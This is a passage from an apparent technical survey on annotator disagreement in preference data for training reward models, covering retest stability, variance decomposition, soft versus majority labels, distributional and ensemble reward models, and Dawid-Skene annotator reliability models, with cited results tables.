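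The 18.6% is doubtful too. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. According to their appendix, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The published figure is close to 28 out of 150, so it may come from adding the two counts. Some labels would also change with any random half of the annotators, particularly in a dataset where 64% of the prompts are borderline by design. Ghafouri and colleagues trained no reward model, and they call it an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators would improve one.

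Direct retests are rarer and smaller. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If everyone had a usual answer for each pair and departed from it equally often, 68% would mean giving the usual answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Choices of "slightly better" were less stable than choices of "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

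Annotators answer other questions more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a few annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Both samples are too small to show how stable preference data is in general, so developers need to measure stability on their own task.

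### Repeats, rewording and swapped order

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend running small pilots and then checking whether each disagreement comes from the task design, from a mistake or ambiguity in the labelling scheme, or from personal judgement that no clarification would remove. Showing annotators some pairs a second time makes the source much easier to identify, and there are three ways to do this.

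Repeating a comparison unchanged measures ordinary instability, including carelessness. Repeating it with the responses in swapped order shows whether an annotator favors one side of the screen. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will seem perfectly consistent on unchanged repeats but will choose the other response every time the order is swapped. Repeating it with the question reworded tests whether the phrasing matters. A fair rewording, in an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, changes "Is this response helpful?" to "Does this response assist the user effectively?" But changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a criterion, so a different answer would be reasonable.

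The unchanged repeats are the baseline for the other two. If annotators repeat 80% of their choices when nothing changes and 70% after a rewording, the rewording accounts for about 10 points of instability. Without the baseline, all 30 points would seem to come from the rewording.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. On a project with 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds 500 judgements, or $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to estimate individual consistency. That is enough for an average over many annotators but not enough to judge one person. With 20 repeats, a person whose true consistency is 80% could easily score from about 60% to 95%.

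A more informative pilot might have 20 annotators judge the same 100 pairs, then judge 45 of them again a few days later, with 15 unchanged, 15 swapped and 15 reworded. This takes 2,900 judgements, or $1,450 at the same price. Each kind of repeat would have 300 observations, enough to distinguish a difference of about 7 points between two kinds from chance, though the difference would need to be somewhat larger if annotators vary a lot in consistency. The repeated pairs should be a random sample. If developers repeat only the pairs that split annotators the first time, opinion will look more changeable than it is, because some of those splits will have happened by chance.

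Adding a few pairs of identical responses is useful because any strong preference between them is an error. In the similarity study, annotators gave these pairs the top score in 46 of 48 checks.

None of these checks can detect whether annotators interpret a word differently. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may do so every time, and will appear to have stable tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. Researchers can also give a random half of the annotators a detailed definition and see whether they disagree less, as annotators did in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

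Higher agreement isn't always an improvement. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers refined their rules for classifying television violence until annotators agreed closely. The rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

### Splitting the variance

With numerical judgements, such as a scale from −2 (Response A is much better) to 2 (Response B is much better), the pilot can also show how much of the variation each source produces. The usual model is a sum:

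judgement = overall average + item + annotator + item-by-annotator interaction + residual

- The **item** part is how far a pair's average differs from the overall average. It reflects what people agree on.
- The **annotator** part is a person's general tendency. When people rate single responses, it is mostly leniency or harshness. In comparisons, leniency cancels out, and what remains is a lean towards whatever Response B stands for, such as the response on the right or the longer one.
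- The **interaction** is a person's lasting reaction to a particular pair, beyond the first two parts.
- The **residual** is whatever would change if the same person judged the same pair again.

An ordinary reward model, which gives everyone the same score, can learn only the item part. A model that knows who is judging could also learn the annotator part and some of the interaction, but no model can learn the residual. The size of the interaction therefore matters to anyone considering personalised reward models, and they can't estimate it from a dataset with only one judgement per person and pair.

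Suppose an annotator scores a pair 1.5 points higher than the item and annotator parts predict. The extra 1.5 could come from a settled taste (the interaction) or a slip (the residual). One judgement gives only their sum, and any division of that sum fits the data equally well. If the same annotator judges the pair again, the interaction is the same both times and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference contains only the two residuals, so the average squared difference is twice the residual variance. If the variance left after removing the item and annotator parts is 1.0, and the average squared difference between repeats is 1.2, the residual variance is 0.6 and the interaction variance is 0.4.

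This calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer. If they do, they will repeat it, and the interaction will look larger than it is. A gap of several days reduces this risk, but changes of opinion during that time count towards the residual.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Why do reviewers disagree?* with one of the largest collections of repeated human judgements. They gathered 134,991 reviews of grant applications from four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of them. They measured disagreement as how far each reviewer's score was from the application's average, and split the variance in that distance rather than the variance in the scores themselves.

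| Source | Share of variance in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Application | 24.1% |
| Funder | 17.0% |
| Reviewer | 3.1% |
| Funding programme | 0.5% |
| Residual | 55.2% |

Some applications were much more divisive than others, but few reviewers consistently scored far from their colleagues. Correcting every reviewer's scores for leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. More than half of the variance is residual. It combines reviewers' lasting views of particular applications with variation that would disappear or reverse on another day, and the two can't be separated without having reviewers score the same application more than once. Better matching of reviewers to applications might reduce disagreement from lasting views, but only more reviews would average out the day-to-day variation.

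The funder row shows that a small group can distort the shares. One funder had only 12 reviewers, and excluding it reduced the funder share from 17.0% to 0.5%.

Some designs can separate part of the item-by-annotator interaction from the residual without exact repeats. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that several language models chose for the same sentences. Each annotator gave several ratings per sentence, so the researchers could estimate an item-by-annotator share of 22.9%, compared with 29.1% for the annotator, 7.3% for the item and 32.6% for the residual. But the residual still includes any lasting reaction an annotator had to one model's emojis for one sentence. The top-ranked model also changed when the researchers left out the first or third annotator, but not when they left out the second.

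Even if the interaction is large, annotators' demographics may not be enough to predict it. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that prompt features explained 27.3% of the variance in harm ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits.

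## Training on every vote instead of the majority

Developers can train on individual votes even when a dataset doesn't record who cast them. The simplest approach keeps the Bradley-Terry model and changes only the label it trains on.

### Separate votes and soft labels

A developer can treat each vote as a separate training example. The necklace pair would become five examples, three labelled "long" and two labelled "short". Or the developer can keep one example and use the soft label, 0.6, in the loss instead of a 1 or a 0. The two methods are equivalent when every pair has the same number of votes.

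Suppose m people judge a pair and k of them choose response A. If p is the predicted probability of choosing A, the separate votes have a total loss of

−[k ln p + (m − k) ln(1 − p)]

Dividing by m, and writing s for the soft label k/m, gives the soft-label loss:

−[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

If m is the same for every pair, the two totals differ only by the constant factor m, so the same scores minimise both.

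Training on each vote separately gives more weight to pairs that more people judged. In HelpSteer2, two more annotators were added when the first three disagreed widely. Training on separate votes gives those pairs five-thirds of the weight of the others, whereas soft labels weight all pairs equally.

Soft labels also need a rule for ties. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, whereas *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) leaves ties out. If two people choose A, one chooses B and one calls a tie, the soft label for A is 0.625 under the first rule and 0.67 under the second.

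In practice, training on separate votes shows the model each pair once per vote, so one epoch on MultiPref's separate votes is four times as much training on the same text as one epoch on its soft labels.

### What the majority label leaves out

The soft-label loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the soft label s, which happens at a margin of ln(s / (1 − s)). This margin is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for a vote of three to two and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for four to one. The majority label is the same for both votes and pushes the margin up without limit, which a soft label does only when the vote is unanimous.

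A soft label from a few votes is a rough estimate of wider opinion. If 60% of all potential annotators prefer the longer of two responses, a panel of five will be unanimous about 9% of the time, and its majority will choose the shorter response about 32% of the time. A reward model can still learn from such labels because it averages over many similar pairs.

Suppose a dataset has thousands of pairs like the necklace one, all with a true split of 60 to 40. Training on every vote leads to a margin of 0.41. The margin from training on majority labels depends on panel size, because it matches the chance that a majority of the panel picks the long response.

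| Votes per pair | Chance that the majority picks "long" | Margin learned from majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 15 | 79% | 1.31 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.70 |

Adding annotators makes the majority-trained model more confident even though people's opinions haven't changed. The higher confidence is correct if the model is meant to predict the majority choice, since a panel of 25 would pick the long response 85% of the time, but wrong if it is meant to predict the share of people who prefer that response.

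### Two theories of when to combine votes

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyzed how majority labels affect a whole model. In their setup, several annotators label each item yes or no, and the probability of a yes is the logistic function of a weighted sum of the item's features. For preference data, the features would be differences between two responses, and the weighted sum would be the reward margin.

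With unlimited data, both methods learn the right relative weights, so both would rank every pair correctly. But majority labels make all the weights too large, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of m, the number of labels per item. The variance of the estimated relative weights also falls more slowly with majority labels, in proportion to 1/√m rather than the 1/m achieved by using every label. Going from one annotator to 16 would cut the variance by a factor of 16 when the model uses every label, but only by roughly 4 when it uses the majority.

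A large panel's majority vote is almost certain in advance except on close items, and such predictable labels give the model little information about where the decision boundary lies. With m votes per item, only about one item in √m is close enough to be informative. Training on the majority instead of every vote therefore loses little information when nearly every item is close to a coin toss, but a lot when close items are rare.

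In this theory, the precision of the every-vote method depends only on the total number of labels, so 16 labels on one item give the same precision as one label on each of 16 items. This supports Stiennon and colleagues' decision to collect single labels on more pairs.

These results assume that the logistic formula is right. If it isn't, perhaps because some annotators are much more erratic than others, the variance of the every-vote method stops falling as the number of annotators grows. The majority-label method keeps improving at its slower rate, which is an argument for using it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, though, majority labels produced worse-calibrated models and more classification errors.

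A more restrictive assumption is that all annotators share the same weights and differ only in how noisily they apply them. Each annotator is then more likely than not to choose the better response. The theory doesn't cover two groups who want opposite things, so it can't predict which method works better when annotators disagree because their tastes differ.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about noise. They recommend separate labels when annotators make many errors or are few in number, and a combined label otherwise. Their argument depends on how many errors a vote removes. If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35% of the time, so the developer has replaced three labels with one that is only slightly more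 accurate than each of them.

The two papers' conclusions differ because their assumptions about errors differ. Cheng and colleagues assume that people err more on close items, so a split vote shows that an item is close. Wei and colleagues assume the same error rate for every item with the same true label, so a split vote is due only to chance.

Preference data look more like the first case. In OpenAI's summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person (recounted in Gooding and Mansoor, 2023, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

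Wei and colleagues tested their theory on images and tables of data, and their results favour majority labels more than the researchers suggest. On photographs with three labels each, about 18% of them wrong, accuracy under the ordinary loss was 89.77% with separate labels and 89.52% with majority labels. A test across three loss functions gave a p-value of 0.708, so the difference could easily be chance, though the researchers mistakenly treat p-values above 0.05 as evidence of a difference. On images with fewer wrong labels and 15 or more labels each, majority labels were better by up to two percentage points. Majority labels also tended to do better on two tasks with only two possible answers. Wei and colleagues think voting removes errors more effectively in tasks of this kind, which include choosing between two responses.

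### Soft and majority labels in reward models

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, separately on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and testing each on 500 held-out pairs from the same dataset. The Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote was no more accurate than the one trained on majority labels, scoring 0.648 against 0.663 on MultiPref and 0.678 against 0.683 on HelpSteer2. With 500 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the comparison doesn't show that majority labels are better either.

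Accuracy was unlikely to show an advantage for training on every vote. Zhang and colleagues counted every annotator's choice in the test, but a model still gets the highest accuracy by ranking the majority's choice first. Soft labels mainly change the size of the margins, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Training on every vote did shrink the margins, making the model less confident in general, including about pairs on which people agreed. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the average predicted probability for the preferred response fell from 0.79 with majority labels to 0.67 with every vote. On pairs that most annotators called ties, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. Both implied margins roughly halved, a slightly larger drop than we would expect from the table above for four votes. The fall was much smaller on HelpSteer2, from 0.75 to 0.72 on the pairs where people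 agreed.

Fang and colleagues ran the same comparison with more datasets and model sizes, and tested the resulting models on two outside benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. Their full results, which include the MultiPref results on RewardBench discussed earlier, are mixed. Base model sizes are in billions of parameters (B), and the better figure in each comparison is in bold.

| Training data and base model | RewardBench accuracy, soft / majority | PPE-P accuracy, soft / majority | PPE-P Brier score, soft / majority |
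|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% / **58.6%** | 55.6% / **56.2%** | **0.248** / 0.288 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% / **73.5%** | 57.3% / **57.4%** | 0.241 / 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | **69.1%** / 64.8% | 59.0% / 59.0% | **0.276** / 0.291 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | **71.3%** / 68.6% | 57.5% / **58.5%** | **0.262** / 0.310 |
| MultiPref, 8B | **72.6%** / 69.0% | **60.4%** / 59.9% | **0.234** / 0.275 |
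| HelpSteer2, 8B | **87.1%** / 85.1% | **60.4%** / 60.0% | 0.248 / **0.235** |

Soft labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench in four of the six cases, including both with the larger model. On PPE-P, the accuracies differed by at most one point. The most consistent benefit was in the Brier score, where soft labels were better in four cases, about equal in one and worse in one. That fits the theory, since majority labels inflate the margins and the Brier score penalises overconfidence. But the results have no error bars, and differences of a point or two may not recur in another training run.

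Fang and colleagues discarded pairs that split exactly 50 to 50, where soft and majority labels differ most. The "votes" in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, so its row is not evidence about disagreement among people.

### Predicting a spread as well as a score

A Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. But a small margin can mean either that all the annotators find the responses about equally good, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. A developer who wants to treat contested pairs differently needs to tell these cases apart.

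Standard reward models are bad at distinguishing pairs that divide annotators from pairs with a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the combined HelpSteer2 scores to predict helpfulness ratings. Its ratings for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 0.86 points for ties, and 1.34 points when annotators had strong preferences on both sides. The model therefore treated the most divisive pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

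Distributional reward models predict a range of opinions about each response. Zhang and colleagues built two kinds. The first gives each response a mean and a variance, so that an annotator's opinion of it is a draw from a normal distribution. The difference between two such draws determines the vote:

- If the difference is within 0.5 of zero, the annotator calls a tie.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1.5, the annotator slightly prefers the better response.
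- If it is larger, the annotator significantly prefers it.

Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted proportions of these votes match the real ones. It also allows opinions of the two responses to be correlated, more strongly if many annotators called the pair a tie. To find contested pairs, the researchers look for close means and large standard deviations.

The second kind predicts what proportion of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. This needs individual ratings, which HelpSteer2 has and MultiPref doesn't.

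The table gives each method's accuracy and its AUROC for detecting pairs with strong preferences on both sides. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
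| Mean and variance, from choices alone | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Both of Zhang and colleagues' models detected contested pairs better than either Bradley-Terry model, and the mean-and-variance version did so without losing accuracy. Part of the improvement came from the data, however, because these models learned from ties, preference strength or ratings, while the Bradley-Terry models learned only which response each annotator chose.

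The third row is a fairer comparison because it uses an earlier method from Siththaranjan and colleagues that ignores ties and preference strength. Detection was still better than with Bradley-Terry, but accuracy fell by more than ten points. So the table doesn't show that adding a variance helps when annotators only choose which response they prefer.

### Why choices alone can't fix the variance

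There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble in that case. Suppose opinions of each response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives Φ(1/√2) = 76%. Multiplying all four numbers by ten also gives 76%.

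Fang and colleagues state in a proposition that adding a constant to every mean doesn't change the predicted vote shares, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. The added constant is harmless, and the Bradley-Terry model allows it too. But because the multiplier can be any positive number, a predicted spread has no fixed unit, and comparisons alone can't determine its size.

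Choosing one unit for the whole model wouldn't solve the problem. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier can differ between prompts. A model could give an uncontroversial prompt a spread of 10 and a divisive one a spread of 1, rescale the means to match, and fit the votes just as well. If a prompt has only two responses, the model also has to estimate the difference between their means and both spreads from a single vote share.

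Ties and preference strength help set the scale of the scores because Zhang and colleagues use fixed cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5. In the example above, about 22% of annotators would call a tie. If all the scores were ten times larger and the cut-offs stayed the same, A would still beat B 76% of the time, but the predicted share of ties would drop to 2%. The actual share of ties can therefore be used to determine the right scale, but not how much of the spread belongs to A and how much to B.

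Fang and colleagues propose a different remedy, which uses judgements of single responses. Choose two fixed thresholds of quality, τ₁ and τ₂, and call them "acceptable" and "good". Let q₁ and q₂ be the proportions of opinions that put a response above each one. Convert the proportions to numbers of standard deviations, z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

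Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 50% find it good, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1. If 98% find another response acceptable and 50% find it good, z₁ is about 2, so the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is again 1. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the first, which we couldn't have learned from one threshold.

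The method recovered both the means and the spreads in simulations where the threshold labels came from the same distribution of opinion as the votes. The experiments on real preference data didn't meet that condition. Preference datasets rarely include ratings of single responses as acceptable or good, so Fang and colleagues had an outside AI model score each response once, using either the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 or one of two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V4. They labeled responses with scores in the bottom quarter as below both thresholds and those in the top quarter as above both.

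These labels record one outside model's judgments, but the formula requires the proportion of people above each threshold. The spread that the reward model learns from them may partly reflect how hard the outside model's judgments are to predict, and it may not match human disagreement.

The method still did well on benchmarks. With the eight-billion-parameter model and MultiPref data, its three versions scored between 80.7% and 83.1% on RewardBench, compared with 78.3% for the mean-and-variance model without thresholds and 72.6% for Bradley-Terry with soft labels. On HelpSteer2 the advantage nearly disappeared. The three versions scored between 87.6% and 88.8%, compared with 88.2% for the model without thresholds and 87.1% for Bradley-Terry. Fang and colleagues also report gains when the reward model is used to train a policy or select its outputs.

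None of the baselines received the outside labels, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from the thresholds or the extra information. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and learning from its verdicts could improve almost any reward model. Copying the judge's verdicts can't explain the whole gain, because the best MultiPref result came from the weaker DeepSeek judge, which scores 81.7%. A fairer test would give a Bradley-Terry model the same low, middle and high labels and measure how much of the gain remained.

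### Several reward models instead of one

A distributional model still gives each response one average score, and these scores produce a single ranking. A single ranking can't represent every pattern of votes, as the earlier example with 100 raters and three responses showed.

Halpern and colleagues use an ensemble of reward models, each with its own ranking and weight. In the example, one model with a weight of 0.51 could rank the responses A, B, C, as 51 of the raters did. Another with a weight of 0.49 could rank them B, C, A, as the other 49 did. The weighted vote would then match the raters' votes exactly on all three pairs.

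An ensemble of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. The size of each model's margin doesn't count. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two quantities.

In theory, the ensemble can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would keep it to 0.01 or less. Halpern and colleagues prove a similar general result, and also that models with extreme preferences can be removed without much loss of calibration. But finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

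They therefore build the ensemble in stages:

1. They train the first reward model on soft labels, with squared error in place of cross-entropy.
2. They subtract the ensemble's current vote share from the human vote share on each pair, which leaves a residual.
3. They train another reward model to fit the residuals, add it to the ensemble and recalculate all the weights.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the ensemble has enough models or stops improving.

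This heuristic has a slightly odd training target. When the ensemble already matches a pair perfectly, the residual is zero, and the formula trains the next model to score whichever response is listed second higher. Ideally, the pair would have no effect on the next model. Recalculating the weights can reduce this problem.

Halpern and colleagues built ensembles of eight models on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and the part of OpenAI's summarisation data with repeated votes. On held-out prompts, two to four models were enough to beat their reference point for a single reward model, and the gains tapered off at around six.

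The reference point is the lowest error possible for a single model that gives only yes-or-no answers, which makes it easier to beat than it sounds. If votes on a pair split three to two, the best such model picks the majority's choice and has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% and have no error.

Always predicting 50% would sometimes beat this bound. If p is the share of votes for the majority's choice, the yes-or-no model's error is (1 − p)², and the error from predicting 50% is (p − 0.5)². The first minus the second is 0.75 − p. The average p is 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so if the held-out pairs resemble the rest, predicting 50% would beat the bound by about 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2. The bound is harder to beat on PersonalLLM, where the average is 76%, and on the summarisation data, where it is 84%. To show that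 several models are worth training, an experiment would have to compare the ensemble with one soft-label Bradley-Terry model on the same pairs.

The models in an ensemble also needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose annotators split 50 to 50 on every pair of three responses, A, B and C. Half might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favourite. The vote shares would be the same if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but then A would be nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying mix can't be inferred from vote shares, and they aim only to find some ensemble that matches those shares.

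The models they found ranked responses differently, with the smallest differences on the summarisation data. But weak models can also disagree because of random errors, so disagreement alone isn't evidence that the models represent distinct views.

A developer could train a separate policy with each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random for each request. This would preserve some variety in the answers, but it would also multiply the cost of training and require the developer to decide which users should get which policy.

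### Dropping or down-weighting contested pairs

Developers who keep a single reward model and majority labels can still use the votes to decide how much each pair counts. They can drop contested pairs, as NVIDIA does, or multiply each pair's loss by a weight that reflects agreement. Gooding and Mansoor trace this weighting in language research back to at least 2012, when Prabhakaran and colleagues penalized mistakes on unanimous items more heavily than mistakes on disputed ones.

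Soft labels are a kind of down-weighting, but they behave differently from a fixed weight once the margin is large. The table compares how strongly one pair with a three-to-two vote pushes the margin during training. The weight of 0.2 in the second row is the majority's lead as a share of the votes.

| Treatment of the pair | Push at a margin of 0 | Push at a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.50 upwards | 0.05 upwards |
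| Majority label with a weight of 0.2 | 0.10 upwards | 0.01 upwards |
| Soft label of 0.6 | 0.10 upwards | 0.35 downwards |
| Dropped | None | None |

The weighted majority label and the soft label have the same effect early in training, but later only the soft label corrects a margin that has grown too large. Dropping a closely split pair lets the model predict any probability for it, even one near 0 or 1, while a soft label near 0.5 trains the model to predict a close vote. Dropping or down-weighting such pairs makes sense if the split came from carelessness or a confusing prompt. If the model is meant to predict the share of people who prefer each response, doing so removes or weakens the most relevant evidence.

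In an early experiment on selecting pairs by agreement, Gooding and Mansoor drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the pairs in OpenAI's summarisation data that had more than one vote. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, one the pairs with the lowest, one a balanced range of agreement, and one a random selection. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs.

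The model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers also measured the rank correlation between each model's scores and experts' ratings of other summaries, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
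| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that training on pairs with a range of annotator agreement works better than training only on those with the highest agreement. They suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs learns superficial signs of quality. This explanation is plausible and fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that low-confidence labels were worth keeping.

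However, they report that the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the balanced one, yet its correlation with factual consistency was 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the balanced set. Such a large difference between two similar samples suggests that much of the variation in the table comes from which pairs were selected. The poor result for the low-agreement set is more convincing. The votes on one pair in the data split 11 to 11, and any single label for such a pair is arbitrary. The experiment doesn't show how the same pairs would have performed with soft labels.

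Selecting pairs by agreement normally requires several votes on each one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a trained distributional model could find contested pairs in datasets with only one vote per pair. At its current accuracy, the model would be a crude filter. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly contested, meaning they have strong preferences on both sides. The model's AUROC is 0.615. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread for strongly contested pairs and for the rest, dropping the fifth of the data it rates most likely to be contested would remove only a third of the strongly contested pairs. About five in six of the dropped pairs would not be strongly contested.

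The detector may be more useful for finding a few extreme cases for people to read. Zhang and colleagues used their rating-distribution model to rank prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 it scored as most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some models had complied and others had refused, and 8 of the prompts were underspecified. The researchers didn't report how common these problems were among the remaining prompts, so it's unclear how much this improves on reading 50 at random.

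## Modelling who gave each vote

If a dataset records who cast each vote, a developer can compare the same person's choices across many pairs. Two kinds of model use this information. Reliability models assume that each pair has one right answer, which some annotators find more often than others. Personalised models assume that people differ in lasting ways, so each person's votes are right for that person. If an annotator keeps choosing the shorter response when everyone else chooses the longer one, a reliability model discounts those votes, whereas a personalised model learns that this person likes short answers.

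### Estimating each annotator's reliability

The standard reliability model dates from 1979 and takes its name from the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the annotator is to give each answer when a particular answer is true. Take an annotator who votes correctly 90% of the time when Response A is better but only 60% of the time when Response B is better:

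| True answer | Votes A | Votes B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The average of the two correct entries is 75%, but that figure alone would hide the annotator's lean towards A.

Nobody knows the true answers or the matrices in advance, so the method estimates each from the other in turn.

1. Start with the vote shares. If two of three annotators chose A, the probability that A is the true answer is 67%.
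2. Estimate the matrices. To find how often an annotator votes A when A is true, add up the probabilities of A over the pairs where the annotator voted A. Then divide by the sum over all the pairs that the annotator judged. The other entries work in the same way.
3. Update the probabilities. For each pair, take the overall share of pairs in which A is true, and multiply it by the chance that each annotator would have voted as they did if A were true. Do the same for B, then divide A's product by the sum of the two.
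4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Here is one update with three invented annotators and six pairs. The last two columns give the probability that A is the true answer.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cara | At the start | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | A | B | A | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.07 |
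| 5 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 6 | B | A | B | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Ana always votes with the majority, while Ben and Cara each vote against it twice. The starting probabilities of A add up to 3 over all six pairs and to 7/3 over the three pairs where Ana voted A. Ana's estimated chance of voting A when A is true is therefore 7/9, or 78%, compared with 2/3 for Ben and Cara. The figures for B are the same because the votes are symmetrical.

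For pair 2, the product for A is 1/2 × 7/9 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 7/81, and the product for B is 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/81. The probability of A rises from 67% to 78% (7/9), because Ana's vote now counts for more than Cara's.

A second round raises Ana's accuracy to 83% and lowers Ben's and Cara's to 64%. With these estimates, if Ana chose A on a new pair and the other two chose B, the chance of A under the model would be 60%. After further rounds, Ana's estimated accuracy reaches 100%. Six pairs are too few to support that conclusion, so the method needs many votes from each annotator.

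Modelling annotators has worked well on tasks with known answers. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) tested six annotator models on four datasets, and they describe such models as better than majority voting at finding the correct labels. According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), confusion matrices have worked well where each item has three labels or fewer, or where some workers are careless or hostile. Preference datasets often have that few votes per pair, but they have no known answers to check the results against.

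The reward model can also include worker reliability directly. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns the rewards and the workers' reliability together. In choice models of the kind it uses, each worker has a number that multiplies the difference in reward between the two responses. A worker whose number is zero picks at random, and one whose number is high nearly always picks the response with the higher reward.

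### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model to preference data. The true answer for each pair can be A, B or a tie. Pairs whose most probable answer is a tie are dropped, and the rest are used for training with the more probable winner as the label. Each annotator's reliability q is the average of the diagonal of their confusion matrix.

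They then weight each remaining pair by how far its reliable annotators agree. Leaving out tied votes, they calculate P, the share of total reliability on one side, and its entropy H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P). Entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. The weight is

½ [tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1]

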